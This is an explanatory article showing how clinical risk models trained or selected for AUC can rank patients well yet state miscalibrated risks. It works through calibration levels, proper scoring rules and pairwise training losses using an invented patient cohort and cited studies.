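# Why training for AUC can produce miscalibrated risk models, and how calibration is lost across subgroups

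## Ranking patients and stating their risk: AUC and calibration

A clinical risk model uses a patient's recorded data, such as age, blood results and earlier diagnoses, to estimate the chance of an outcome such as a heart attack in the next ten years, a malignant tumour or a clot in the leg. Some decisions require only a ranking of patients, as when a clinic with fifty appointments must choose whom to call. Clinicians need the risk itself when a guideline sets the treatment threshold at 10%, or when a patient asks how likely the outcome is. Statisticians call a model's ability to rank patients correctly *discrimination*, and they mostly measure it with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. They call agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies *calibration*.

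A model can have a good AUC without good calibration, or the reverse. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a validation study that compared two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in 2 million UK patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. *Calibration* also cites systematic reviews which found that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination, the ability to rank patients that AUC measures. Miscalibration can get worse when developers train a model to rank well, or keep whichever candidate has the highest AUC, because a model can rank patients well even if its predicted risks are all too high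 or too low. The resulting error can differ between groups of patients.

### Scores, true risks and ordered pairs

A *score* is the number a model gives a patient, whether or not it is a probability. The *true risk* η(x) is the probability of the outcome among all patients with recorded features x. It is "true" only relative to those features, because patients with the same x may differ in ways that a further test would reveal. The *base rate* π is the share of the whole population that has the outcome. Patients who have the outcome are *cases* and the rest are *non-cases*.

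To draw the ROC curve, pick a cut-off and flag everyone who scores at or above it. The share of cases among whom the flag is correct is the sensitivity, and the share of non-cases with a flag is the false positive rate. Lower the cut-off step by step, plot sensitivity against the false positive rate, and the points trace the curve. The area under it has a second meaning that is easier to hold on to. Draw one case and one non-case at random, with scores s₁ and s₀. Then

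AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

the probability that the case has the higher score, with ties counting half. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe it as the proportion of case and non-case pairs that the model puts in the right order. A coin-flip model has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranker an AUC of 1. No value in between marks the point where a model becomes useful, they add, because the AUC leaves out the costs of wrong decisions.

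An invented population makes this concrete. Take 10,000 patients in three groups whose true risks are 0.5%, 4% and 20%.

| Group | Patients | True risk | Cases | Non-cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 7,960 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 4% | 60 | 1,440 |
| High | 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 9,800 |

Suppose a model assigns each patient exactly these true risks. There are 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs of a case and a non-case. The model correctly gives the case the higher score when a high-risk case is paired with a middle-risk or low-risk non-case (100 × 9,400 = 940,000 pairs) and when a middle-risk case is paired with a low-risk non-case (60 × 7,960 = 477,600 pairs). Another 444,800 pairs are ties because both patients come from the same group, and in the remaining 97,600 the non-case has the higher score. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the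 AUC is (1,417,600 + 222,400) / 1,960,000 = 0.837.

*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) defines the AUC with "greater than or equal", so a tie counts as a success. The formula in the 2024 guidance uses a strict inequality, so a tie counts for nothing. The choice makes no difference when scores are finely graded, but in the example cohort the first rule would give an AUC of 0.950 and the second 0.723. From here on, a tie counts as half a success, which matches the area under the ROC curve when straight lines join its points.

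An AUC of 0.837 is also the maximum for these features. Menon and colleagues explain that no score built on the same features can have a higher AUC than the true risk, or than any strictly increasing transformation of it. Forty of the 200 cases are in the low group, and the recorded features don't distinguish them from the other 7,960 people in it.

A second model triples every risk, to 1.5%, 12% and 60%. The order of the patients is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.837. But the mean prediction is now 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.05 × 60% = 6%, so the model predicts 600 cases where 200 occur. A third model gives everyone a risk of 2%. It predicts the right total, 200 cases, but every pair is a tie, so its AUC is 0.5.

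Models fitted to real data can have similar AUCs but different calibration. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to the same six predictors in 6,087 patients with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, 1,146 of whom had one. The AUCs ran from 0.81 to 0.84, yet the random forest overestimated risk and the support vector machine underestimated it over parts of the risk range. For one patient, ordinary logistic regression gave a risk of 1.1% and a penalised version gave 2.8%. Both models had an AUC of 0.84, and the usual 2% threshold for action lies between the two predictions. The researchers tested the models on the same patients they had trained them on, so the study doesn't show how large these errors would be in new patients.

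### Four levels of calibration

"Well calibrated" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sorted these meanings into four levels in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

*Mean calibration* requires only that the average predicted risk equal the base rate. The model that gives everyone 2% meets this requirement, but the tripled model doesn't, because its average prediction is 6% and the base rate is 2%.

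*Weak calibration* also requires the predictions to have the right spread. A logistic regression of the outcome on L = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of each predicted risk p, models the log-odds of the outcome as α + βL. The coefficient β is the *calibration slope*. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The *calibration intercept* is the estimate of α when β is fixed at 1. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk overall. Weak calibration holds when the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

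For the tripled model, the intercept is about −1.48 and the slope about 0.84. The slope is below 1 because tripling a risk adds more to the log-odds when the risk is higher. Going from 0.5% to 1.5% adds 1.11, while going from 20% to 60% adds 1.79. The 2019 paper on calibration describes a clinical case of the same pattern. A model for obstructive coronary artery disease was developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. In 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its predictions were too high and too spread out, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

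A poor model can still be weakly calibrated. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, has a calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 on its own development data, however good or bad the model is. One simulation in the hierarchy paper entered a skewed biomarker into the model without the logarithm that its true effect required. With 10,000 patients, the intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible curve of observed against predicted risk still deviated from the diagonal.

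*Moderate calibration*, which is what most people mean by "calibration", requires that among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, one in four has the outcome. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | s = p) = p for every value p that the model predicts. This condition is weaker than it sounds. The model that gives everyone 2% meets it, since 2% of all patients have the outcome. So does a model that gives the high group 20% and both the low and middle groups 1.05% (100 cases in 9,500 patients), even though the 1,500 middle-risk patients have a true risk of 4%, about four times their prediction.

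*Strong calibration* rules that out. It requires the predicted risk to match the observed rate for every pattern of features, which means the model returns η(x) itself. Van Calster and colleagues regard this as unrealistic. They simulated four predictors with three levels each, giving 81 patterns. Although the model had the correct form, the patterns did not lie on the diagonal with 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 more to test it. They did so only with 10 million of each. Van Calster and colleagues recommend aiming for moderate calibration, and they prove that acting on a moderately calibrated model never has a lower net benefit (true positives minus suitably weighted false positives) than treating everyone or treating no one.

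*Subgroup calibration* falls between the moderate and strong levels and requires calibration within each of several named groups, such as men and women. A model can be moderately calibrated in the whole population but miscalibrated in a subgroup, for the same reason that the lumped model could be right at 1.05% and wrong for everyone in the middle group.

### What the usual measures miss

Researchers usually report calibration with several summary numbers, each of which can look fine even when the model is miscalibrated. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), guidance first released in 2024 and published in final form in December 2025, illustrates these measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignancy, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.911.

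The *observed-to-expected ratio* (O:E) divides the number of cases by the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX it was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignancies than the model predicted. For the tripled model it is 200/600, or 0.33. The ratio can be 1 even when individual predictions are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. In a simulation, Van Calster and colleagues took correct risks and randomly added or subtracted 4 percentage points for nearly every patient. The ratio stayed at 1.000 and the calibration intercept at −0.001, but the slope dropped to 0.885.

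The intercept and slope together detect more miscalibration, but they summarize the calibration curve in two numbers, so a bend in the middle may not show up in either. For ADNEX, the intercept was 0.81 and the slope was 0.93, meaning the predicted risks were too low overall but spread about right. The slope is undefined for a model that gives everyone the same risk, because L does not vary.

The *integrated calibration index* (ICI) is the average absolute gap between a patient's predicted risk and the observed rate at that prediction, as estimated by a smoothed curve. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the same gap after grouping patients into bins. ADNEX had an ICI of 0.094 and an ECE of 0.091, so the average gap was about 9 percentage points. Neither number shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk, or where the errors occur, and both depend on how the analyst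 smooths or bins. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) likewise describes older methods that rely on binning as unstable.

When the outcome is rare, the average absolute gap can be small even if some predictions are far off. The tripled model's average gap is 0.04, although its predictions for the 500 patients at highest risk are each 40 percentage points too high. A model that predicted zero risk for all 10,000 patients would do better, at 0.02, and the model that predicts 2% for everyone scores a perfect 0. This last model is a counterexample to the guidance, which lists both the ICI and the ECE as measures that only the correct probabilities can optimise.

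Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a smoothed plot of observed against predicted risk, with its uncertainty, alongside the AUC. They prefer this plot to any statistic that summarizes it. The hierarchy paper suggests using at least 200 cases and 200 non-cases, which at a base rate of 2% means about 10,000 patients. A separate plot for each subgroup would need that many patients per subgroup. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test can't replace the plot, because its p-value does not show the size or direction of the error.

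### Proper losses, and how they split

There is another way to judge a predicted risk, patient by patient, with a loss that compares the prediction p with what happened, Y = 1 for a case and Y = 0 for a non-case. Two are standard:

- the *Brier score*, (p − Y)²
- the *log loss*, −ln p for a case and −ln(1 − p) for a non-case

Both are *proper*: their expected value is lowest when the model states the true risk. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. A patient with true risk η has an expected loss of

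η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η),

and since the last term does not involve p, the minimum is at p = η and nowhere else. For the log loss, setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the same answer.

Losses that look reasonable can fail this test. The expected value of the absolute error |p − Y| is η + p(1 − 2η), which increases with p whenever η is below one half, so its minimum is at p = 0. In the example cohort, a model that predicts the true risks has a mean absolute error of 0.035, and a model that predicts zero risk for everyone has an error of 0.02. The true risks maximize the AUC, but so do the tripled risks. Van Calster and colleagues call such a measure semi-proper.

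A proper loss can be low for two separate reasons, and the arithmetic keeps them apart. Take all patients with the score s, and let C be the share of them who have the outcome. The algebra above, with C in place of η, gives their average Brier score as

(s − C)² + C(1 − C).

The first term is the calibration part, and it is zero when the score matches the observed rate. The second depends only on which patients share a score, not on the score's value. It is small when nearly all or nearly none of the patients who share a score have the outcome. Averaged over the population, C(1 − C) equals π(1 − π) minus the variance of C, so the loss falls as the observed rates differ more across scores. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that the same split holds for every strictly proper loss and for outcomes with more than two categories. He writes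 the loss as the uncertainty of the outcome, minus what he calls resolution, plus reliability. For the tripled model, this is 0.0196 − 0.0019 + 0.0090 = 0.0268.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, arrange the pieces differently, so that the last one is the loss that would remain if the model stated η(x) exactly. Between that and the calibration part they put a *grouping* term, the average of (C − η)², which measures how much the model loses by giving the same score to patients whose true risks differ. On the example cohort the three models come out like this:

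| Model | AUC | Calibration part | Grouping part | Irreducible part | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.837 | 0 | 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0177 | 0.075 |
| Risks tripled | 0.837 | 0.0090 | 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0268 | 0.102 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0177 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |

The tripled model has the same AUC as the true risks, while the constant model, which gives every patient the same number, does no better than chance. Under either proper loss, the tripled model is the worst of the three. The cohort is small and its numbers are extreme, so it doesn't support a general rule about the size of the effect, but the causes of the two failures are general. The tripled model groups patients as well as the true risks do, and all of its excess loss comes from getting the level of risk wrong. The constant model gets the overall level right but uses none of the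 information in the features.

The split also explains what happened when Van Calster and colleagues refitted ADNEX's predictions to the 894 women with a logistic curve, a simple form of recalibration. The Brier score fell from 0.133 to 0.118 and the O:E ratio from 1.23 to 1.00, while the AUC stayed at 0.911. A rising curve keeps patients in the same order and never merges two different scores, so the whole improvement in the Brier score came from the calibration part.

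## Why AUC says nothing about the level of predicted risk

Refitting ADNEX's predictions improved them without changing the AUC, and predictions can also get far worse without changing it. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every ADNEX risk by 100, which would leave the AUC the same but give no woman a predicted risk above 1%. The usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, so surgeons who followed the model would choose the conservative operation for every woman, including those with a malignancy.

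Evaluating a model only by its AUC can't reveal an error like this, and training only to maximise the AUC can't correct it. The second claim depends on several steps, some of which hold only under certain conditions.

### Many scores share the highest AUC

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If φ is any strictly increasing function, then s₁ > s₀ exactly when φ(s₁) > φ(s₀), and ties remain ties, so both terms in the AUC formula keep their values. Menon and Williamson (2016) explain in *Bipartite Ranking* that the whole ROC curve also stays the same. A threshold of t on the original scores flags the same patients as a threshold of φ(t) on the transformed scores.

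Milder distortions than dividing by 100 can also leave AUC unchanged. In an example from *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a compressed forecast equals 3/8 plus a quarter of the true risk. Its predictions all lie between 0.375 and 0.625, even for people whose true risk is near 0 or 1. The true risks and the compressed forecast both have an AUC of 0.833, but the compressed forecast has a worse Brier score (0.214 versus 0.167).

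A score has the highest possible AUC when it ranks patients in order of true risk. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis show this in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* by considering one pair of patients at a time. If the two patients' true risks are η and η′, the chance that the first is a case and the second isn't is η(1 − η′), and the chance of the reverse is η′(1 − η). The difference is η − η′, so it is always better to put the patient with the higher true risk first, and each pair in the wrong order loses, on average, |η − η′| correctly ordered pairs of a case and a non-case. In the example cohort, a score that swapped the middle and high groups would put 1,500 × 500 = 750,000 pairs of patients in the wrong order, with an average loss of 0.16 for each. That is a net loss of 120,000 correctly ordered pairs of a case and a non-case, and the AUC would fall from 0.837 to 0.776.

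AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true risk η also reaches the maximum AUC. In the example cohort, predicted risks of 97%, 98% and 99% reach it, but their log loss is 3.54, compared with 0.075 for the true risks.

### Only the true risk is also calibrated

Menon and colleagues prove that a calibrated score with the highest possible AUC must equal the true risk. They write the score as s = c(η), where η is the true risk and c is strictly increasing. If the score is calibrated, a share v of the patients with score v has the outcome. Because c is strictly increasing, these patients are exactly those with true risk c⁻¹(v), so a share c⁻¹(v) of them has the outcome. Therefore v = c⁻¹(v) for every score v, and s = η.

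The first line of the proof is slightly too strong. A score can reach the highest AUC without being a function of η, because it may give different scores to patients with the same true risk. A model could randomly assign 0.4% to half of the 8,000 low-risk patients and 0.6% to the other half, and its AUC would still be 0.837. The conclusion still holds because patients with the same score must have the same true risk, since tying patients with different risks would lower the AUC. If the score is also calibrated, it must equal that risk.

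The AUC cannot distinguish the true risks from other scores that rank patients equally well, so a model with the best possible AUC can still give wrong probabilities. Narasimhan and Agarwal's *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability* shows that a good probability model is automatically a good ranker, with an AUC that falls short of the maximum by at most the model's mean absolute error divided by π(1 − π). Turning a good ranker into a good probability model takes an extra step, because the map from scores to probabilities depends on the population and must be estimated from outcome data. With the best increasing map, the excess squared error is at most √(8π(1 − π)Δ), where Δ is the shortfall in AUC. This bound goes to zero as the AUC approaches its maximum, but it is loose when the outcome is rare. At a base rate of 2%, an AUC 0.01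 below the maximum gives a bound of 0.04, while assigning everyone in the example cohort a risk of 2% has an excess error of only 0.0019.

### The base rate drops out

A second reason is that the AUC does not depend on the base rate. It compares a random case with a random non-case, so it is the same whether cases are 2% or 20% of the population, provided the distributions of features among cases and among non-cases stay fixed. Menon and Williamson state that this holds for any score.

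The true risk in each group depends on the base rate, π. The odds of the outcome in a group are π/(1 − π) multiplied by the group's *likelihood ratio*, which is the proportion of cases who are in the group divided by the proportion of non-cases who are in it.

| Group | Share of cases | Share of non-cases | Likelihood ratio | True risk, base rate 2% | True risk, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
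| Low | 20% | 81.2% | 0.25 | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Middle | 30% | 14.7% | 2.04 | 4% | 34% |
| High | 50% | 4.1% | 12.25 | 20% | 75% |

For the high group, the odds are 12.25 × 1/49 = 0.25 at a base rate of 2% and 12.25 × 1/4 = 3.06 at a base rate of 20%. The AUC depends only on the two columns of shares. A randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case with probability 0.5 × (0.812 + 0.147) + 0.3 × 0.812 = 0.723. Ties add 0.113, so the AUC is 0.837 in both populations.

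Suppose a hospital where 20% of patients have the outcome adopts the model that was exactly right when 2% had it. For every 10,000 patients, the model predicts 371 cases, but 2,000 occur. A similar shift happens when a model built in general practice is used in a specialist clinic, although the feature patterns of cases and non-cases would probably change as well.

The ROC curve contains more information than the area under it. Its slope at each point is the likelihood ratio for patients at that point in the ranking, so the example cohort's curve has three straight segments with slopes of 12.25, 2.04 and 0.25. Combining these slopes with the base rate gives the true risk at each point in the ranking. However, the base rate must come from another source, and the slopes can't be recovered from the AUC.

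### Conditions and exceptions

A model trained to maximise AUC can still be perfectly calibrated, because the true risks are among the scores with the highest AUC. But nothing in the objective favours the true risks over other scores with the same ranking. Training for AUC therefore tends to leave the level of risk wrong, though we can't estimate from this argument alone how often that happens or how large the errors are.

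The true risks do not always maximise the expected AUC on a finite set of patients. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, shows that they can fail to do so when patients' outcomes depend on each other. His example has four patients. With probability 1/2 the first two both have the outcome, with probability 7/16 only the third does, and with probability 1/16 only the fourth does. Ranking them by their true risks (1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16) gives an expected AUC of 0.646, while moving the third patient to the top gives 0.688. This happens because a correctly ordered pair counts for 1/3 when there is one case among the four and for only 1/4 when there are two. Byrne calls the example contrived and proves that the problem disappears if outcomes are independent or if the number of cases is known in advance. In most clinical risk models, outcomes are close enough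 to independent, but they might not be when an infection is spreading through a single ward.

A more common problem is a model that is too simple. The results above assume that some available score ranks patients in the same order as η. Menon and colleagues point out that if no linear score does, the best linear ranker and the best linear probability model may be different models. Suppose a blood marker is 0 in 60% of cases, 10 in the other 40%, and 1 in every non-case, so that both low and high values are dangerous. A linear score can only rise or fall with the marker. The falling score has an AUC of 0.6. Logistic regression picks the rising score, which has an AUC of 0.4, because the marker averages 4 among cases and 1 among non-cases. The choice of objective therefore changes the ranking, and no increasing map can turn either score into the true risks. AUC still doesn't determine the level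 of predicted risk, because any increasing transformation of either score leaves its AUC unchanged.

A model trained for ranking still predicts risks at some level, but parts of the training other than the AUC determine that level. Suppose a model computes the score b + wᵀx, where x is the patient's features and w their weights, and the logistic function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Changing b shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. An intercept near −3.9 suits an outcome with a 2% base rate, but with b = 0 a patient with average (standardised) features gets a risk of 50%. If b starts at zero and training doesn't change it, that patient's predicted risk stays at 50%. Menon and colleagues leave the intercept out of their ranking objective. They also add a penalty on large weights, which pulls the scores closer together by an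 amount that depends on the strength of the penalty and not on how spread out the true risks are. The smooth losses that developers use in place of the AUC depend on the size of score differences, so they restrict the scale more than the AUC does. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 like probabilities, but their level is right only if the starting values, the penalty and the output function happen to combine that way.

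### When a better ROC curve means better probabilities

Ranking results do carry over to probabilities in one setting. Menon and Williamson prove that if two calibrated scores have smooth ROC curves, and the first score's curve lies on or above the second's everywhere, then the first score is at least as good on every proper loss.

The proof uses the fact that any proper loss is a weighted mixture of simple losses, one for each decision threshold c. At threshold c, a missed case has a loss of 1 − c and a false positive has a loss of c. For a calibrated score, the cut-off c minimises the expected loss at threshold c. The higher curve has at least the same sensitivity at the false positive rate this cut-off gives on the lower curve, so its expected loss there is no greater. Moving to the higher curve's own best cut-off can only reduce the loss further. Since this holds at every threshold, it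 holds for any proper loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* extends the result by showing that the ROC curves of calibrated forecasts cross exactly as many times as their curves of expected loss against threshold.

Both conditions matter. Without calibration the result fails, as the tripled model shows. Its ROC curve lies above the diagonal, which is the curve of the model that gives everyone 2%, but its Brier score and log loss are worse than that model's. Comparing raw curves can also fail to show that one forecast is better. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) notes that one forecast can dominate another on the concave hulls of their curves (the curves they have after a monotone recalibration) without dominating on the raw ones.

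The other condition is that one curve is higher everywhere, which a larger AUC doesn't guarantee. The table compares the true risks in the example cohort with two coarser models. One assigns the high group a risk of 20% and everyone else 1.05%, and the other assigns the low group 0.5% and everyone else 8%. All three are calibrated. The last two columns give the total cost per 10,000 patients at thresholds of 2% and 10%.

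| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Cost at 2% | Cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.837 | 0.0177 | 0.0754 | 76 | 130 |
| 20% and 1.05% | 0.730 | 0.0179 | 0.0805 | 106 | 130 |
| 8% and 0.5% | 0.806 | 0.0187 | 0.0809 | 76 | 180 |

The curve of the true risks is never below the other two, and the true risks do at least as well in every column. The curves of the two coarser models cross. The model with an AUC of 0.806 does better at a threshold of 2%, because it separates out the middle group, but it flags nobody at 10% and has the worse Brier score and log loss. The ranking of these two models reverses at a threshold of 4%.

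The AUC ranks one model above the other here because it averages the costs at different thresholds using weights that depend on the model. Menon and Williamson, building on work by the statistician David Hand, show that for a calibrated model the AUC is one minus a scaled average of these costs, with each threshold weighted by the share of patients who have that predicted risk. For the model with the AUC of 0.730, the weights are 95% on a threshold of 1.05% and 5% on a threshold of 20%. For the other model, they are 80% on 0.5% and 20% on 8%. Hand called the AUC incoherent because the weight on a threshold should depend on the clinical decision, not on the model being tested.

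## What pairwise training losses do and do not fix

Developers who train for a high AUC minimise a smooth substitute, a *pairwise loss*, which depends on the difference in score between a case and a non-case. Training with some of these losses gives the correct odds ratio between any two patients, but none measures how common the outcome is.

### From counting pairs to a smooth loss

On a set of training data, the AUC is a count of correctly ordered pairs. A very small change to a model's weights usually reorders no pairs, so the count stays the same. *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification* (2023) describes the AUC as piecewise constant, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so a zero gradient gives it no direction to follow. *One-Pass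 AUC Optimization* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2013) adds that maximising the AUC directly often leads to an NP-hard problem, meaning one with no known efficient solution method.

Instead, developers choose a function ℓ(d), where d = f(x) − f(x′) is the score of a case minus the score of a non-case, and minimise its average over all such pairs. *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (Yang and Ying, 2022) lists eleven of these functions. The table gives the values of the most common ones for a pair in the wrong order (d = −1), a tie, and two pairs in the right order.

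| Loss | ℓ(d) | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking error (1 − AUC) | 1, ½ or 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵈ | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Squared | (1 − d)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − d)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking error depends only on the sign of d, while the other losses also depend on its size. The squared loss is unusual because it is as high for a correctly ordered pair with d = 3 as for a misordered pair with d = −1.

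### The intercept cancels

Write the linear score as f(x) = b + θᵀx, with intercept b and weights θ. For a case x and a non-case x′,

d = (b + θᵀx) − (b + θᵀx′) = θᵀ(x − x′).

The intercept b cancels out of the score difference d, so the derivative of ℓ(d) with respect to b is ℓ′(d) × (1 − 1) = 0 for every pair, whatever the data and whichever loss the developer picked. Gradient descent therefore leaves b where it started. The same is true of the constant in the last layer of a neural network, as long as the loss uses the raw scores. *Stochastic Proximal AUC Maximization* (2019) shows this another way for a linear model, by writing the squared loss entirely in terms of each patient's distance from the class average and the distance between the two class averages. Adding a constant to every score changes neither distance.

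The derivative of the ordinary log loss with respect to the intercept b is the average of p − Y, the predicted risk minus the outcome. It is zero only when the mean predicted risk equals the base rate. If a model starts out predicting 50% for everyone in the example cohort, the gradient is 0.48, and training lowers the intercept until the model predicts 200 cases. Pairwise training does not correct the intercept. If a developer uses only pairs from within the same subgroup, each subgroup has its own uncorrected constant.

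### Losses that get the odds ratios right

Let g₁(x) be the share of cases with features x and g₀(x) the share of non-cases, so that the likelihood ratio is LR(x) = g₁(x)/g₀(x). Uematsu and Lee, in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, work out which score has the lowest expected loss when the model can be any function of the features. Their Theorem 2 applies to a loss that is convex and differentiable, with ℓ′(d) < 0 everywhere, and that satisfies

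ℓ′(−d) / ℓ′(d) = exp(d/α)

for every d and some positive number α. The best score is then

f*(x) = α ln LR(x) + β,

where β can be any constant.

To prove it, take two feature patterns, v and v′, and let d = f(v) − f(v′). A random pair has the case at v and the non-case at v′ with probability g₁(v)g₀(v′), and the reverse with probability g₁(v′)g₀(v). Together these pairs contribute

g₁(v)g₀(v′) ℓ(d) + g₁(v′)g₀(v) ℓ(−d)

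to the expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives ℓ′(−d)/ℓ′(d) = LR(v)/LR(v′). The left side equals exp(d/α), so the best difference is d = α[ln LR(v) − ln LR(v′)]. That is the best difference for these two patterns considered alone, and in general no single score could achieve the best difference for every two patterns at once. Here one can, because α ln LR(x) has exactly these differences. Adding β changes none of them.

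For the logistic loss, ℓ′(d) = −1/(1 + eᵈ) and the ratio is eᵈ, so α = 1. For the exponential loss, ℓ′(d) = −e⁻ᵈ and the ratio is e²ᵈ, so α = ½. RankNet, a neural network ranking method, uses the logistic loss. RankBoost, which combines many weak rankings into a stronger one, uses the exponential loss.

The value of α matters for calibration because the log-odds of the true risk are

ln(η/(1 − η)) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln LR(x).

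Under the logistic loss, the best score therefore equals the log-odds of the true risk plus an unknown constant, so its calibration slope is 1 and its calibration intercept can be anything. Under the exponential loss, the score is half as spread out as it should be, so the slope is 2 and the intercept is again arbitrary. In general, the slope is 1/α. Yang and Ying give both losses with an adjustable factor c that multiplies d, which makes α equal to 1/c for the logistic loss and 1/(2c) for the exponential loss. A developer might tune c only to make training run smoothly, but c also determines how extreme the predicted risks are.

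Menon and Williamson's formula explains why the logistic loss gets this far. If exactly one of two patients has the outcome, the log-odds that it is the first patient equal the first patient's true log-odds of the outcome minus the second's. In the example cohort, if exactly one of a high-risk and a middle-risk patient has the outcome, the odds are 12.25/2.04, or 6 to 1, that it is the high-risk patient. Pairwise logistic training is an ordinary logistic regression on such pairs. It can learn that the odds differ by a factor of 6, but risks of 86% and 50% fit that factor as well as the true risks of 20% and 4%. Case-control studies have the same limit. They yield odds ratios but not absolute risks, because the investigators decide how many cases and non-cases to recruit.

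These results assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent ln LR(x). A linear model that can't represent it may not have a calibration slope of 1 when trained with the pairwise logistic loss, but ordinary logistic regression would still have a slope of 1 on its development data.

### The example cohort under two losses

Suppose the constant is zero, as it might be if b starts at zero, and a developer passes the scores through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The log likelihood ratios of the three groups are −1.40, 0.71 and 2.51.

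| Model | Low | Middle | High | Mean | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.5% | 4% | 20% | 2% | 1 |
| Pairwise logistic loss | 19.8% | 67.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 1 |
| Pairwise exponential loss | 33.2% | 58.8% | 77.8% | 39.2% | 2 |

All three models have the maximum AUC of 0.837. The model trained with the pairwise logistic loss predicts about 3,050 cases where 200 occur. Its ordinary log loss is 0.448, compared with 0.075 for the true risks and 0.098 for a model that assigns everyone a 2% risk.

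Adding a single constant, ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89, corrects the logistic model's scores. They become −5.29, −3.18 and −1.39, which the sigmoid converts to probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 20%.

A shift isn't enough for the exponential model. The shift that brings the mean prediction down to 2% gives risks of 1.3%, 3.6% and 8.4%. The predicted total is right, but the 500 patients with a true risk of 20% now fall below a treatment threshold of 10%. The developer has to double the scores and then subtract 3.89. Menon and Williamson list 1/(1 + e⁻²ᶠ) as the function that converts exponential-loss scores to probabilities, so the factor of two is known in advance, and the error arises only when software applies the standard sigmoid.

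### The squared loss

The squared loss does not satisfy the condition in Theorem 2. For any two patterns alone, the score difference that minimizes the loss is (LR − LR′)/(LR + LR′). In the example cohort, this is 0.78 between the low and middle groups, 0.71 between the middle and high groups, and 0.96 between the low and high groups. Since 0.78 and 0.71 add up to 1.49, not 0.96, no score can have all three differences. The score that minimizes the overall loss is a compromise that depends on how common each pattern is.

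That compromise has a simple form. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean scores of cases and non-cases, and let D = m₁ − m₀. If f is the best score, then a small change to the score at any single pattern x leaves the average of (1 − f(x) + f(x′))² unchanged to first order, which gives

g₁(x)(1 − f(x) + m₀) = g₀(x)(1 − m₁ + f(x)).

Now define the *balanced risk* w(x) = g₁(x)/(g₁(x) + g₀(x)), the risk that a patient with features x would have if cases and non-cases were equally common. Dividing the equation by g₁(x) + g₀(x) and rearranging gives

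f(x) = (2 − D) w(x) − (1 − m₁).

Averaging this over cases, averaging it over non-cases and subtracting gives D = (2 − D)Δ, where Δ is the mean balanced risk among cases minus the mean among non-cases. Hence D = 2Δ/(1 + Δ), 2 − D = 2/(1 + Δ), and

f*(x) = constant + 2w(x)/(1 + Δ).

The constant can take any value, because adding the same number to f(x), m₁ and m₀ leaves the first equation unchanged. The balanced risk rises with the likelihood ratio, so this score ranks patients correctly. Gao and colleagues prove the same result with a different argument.

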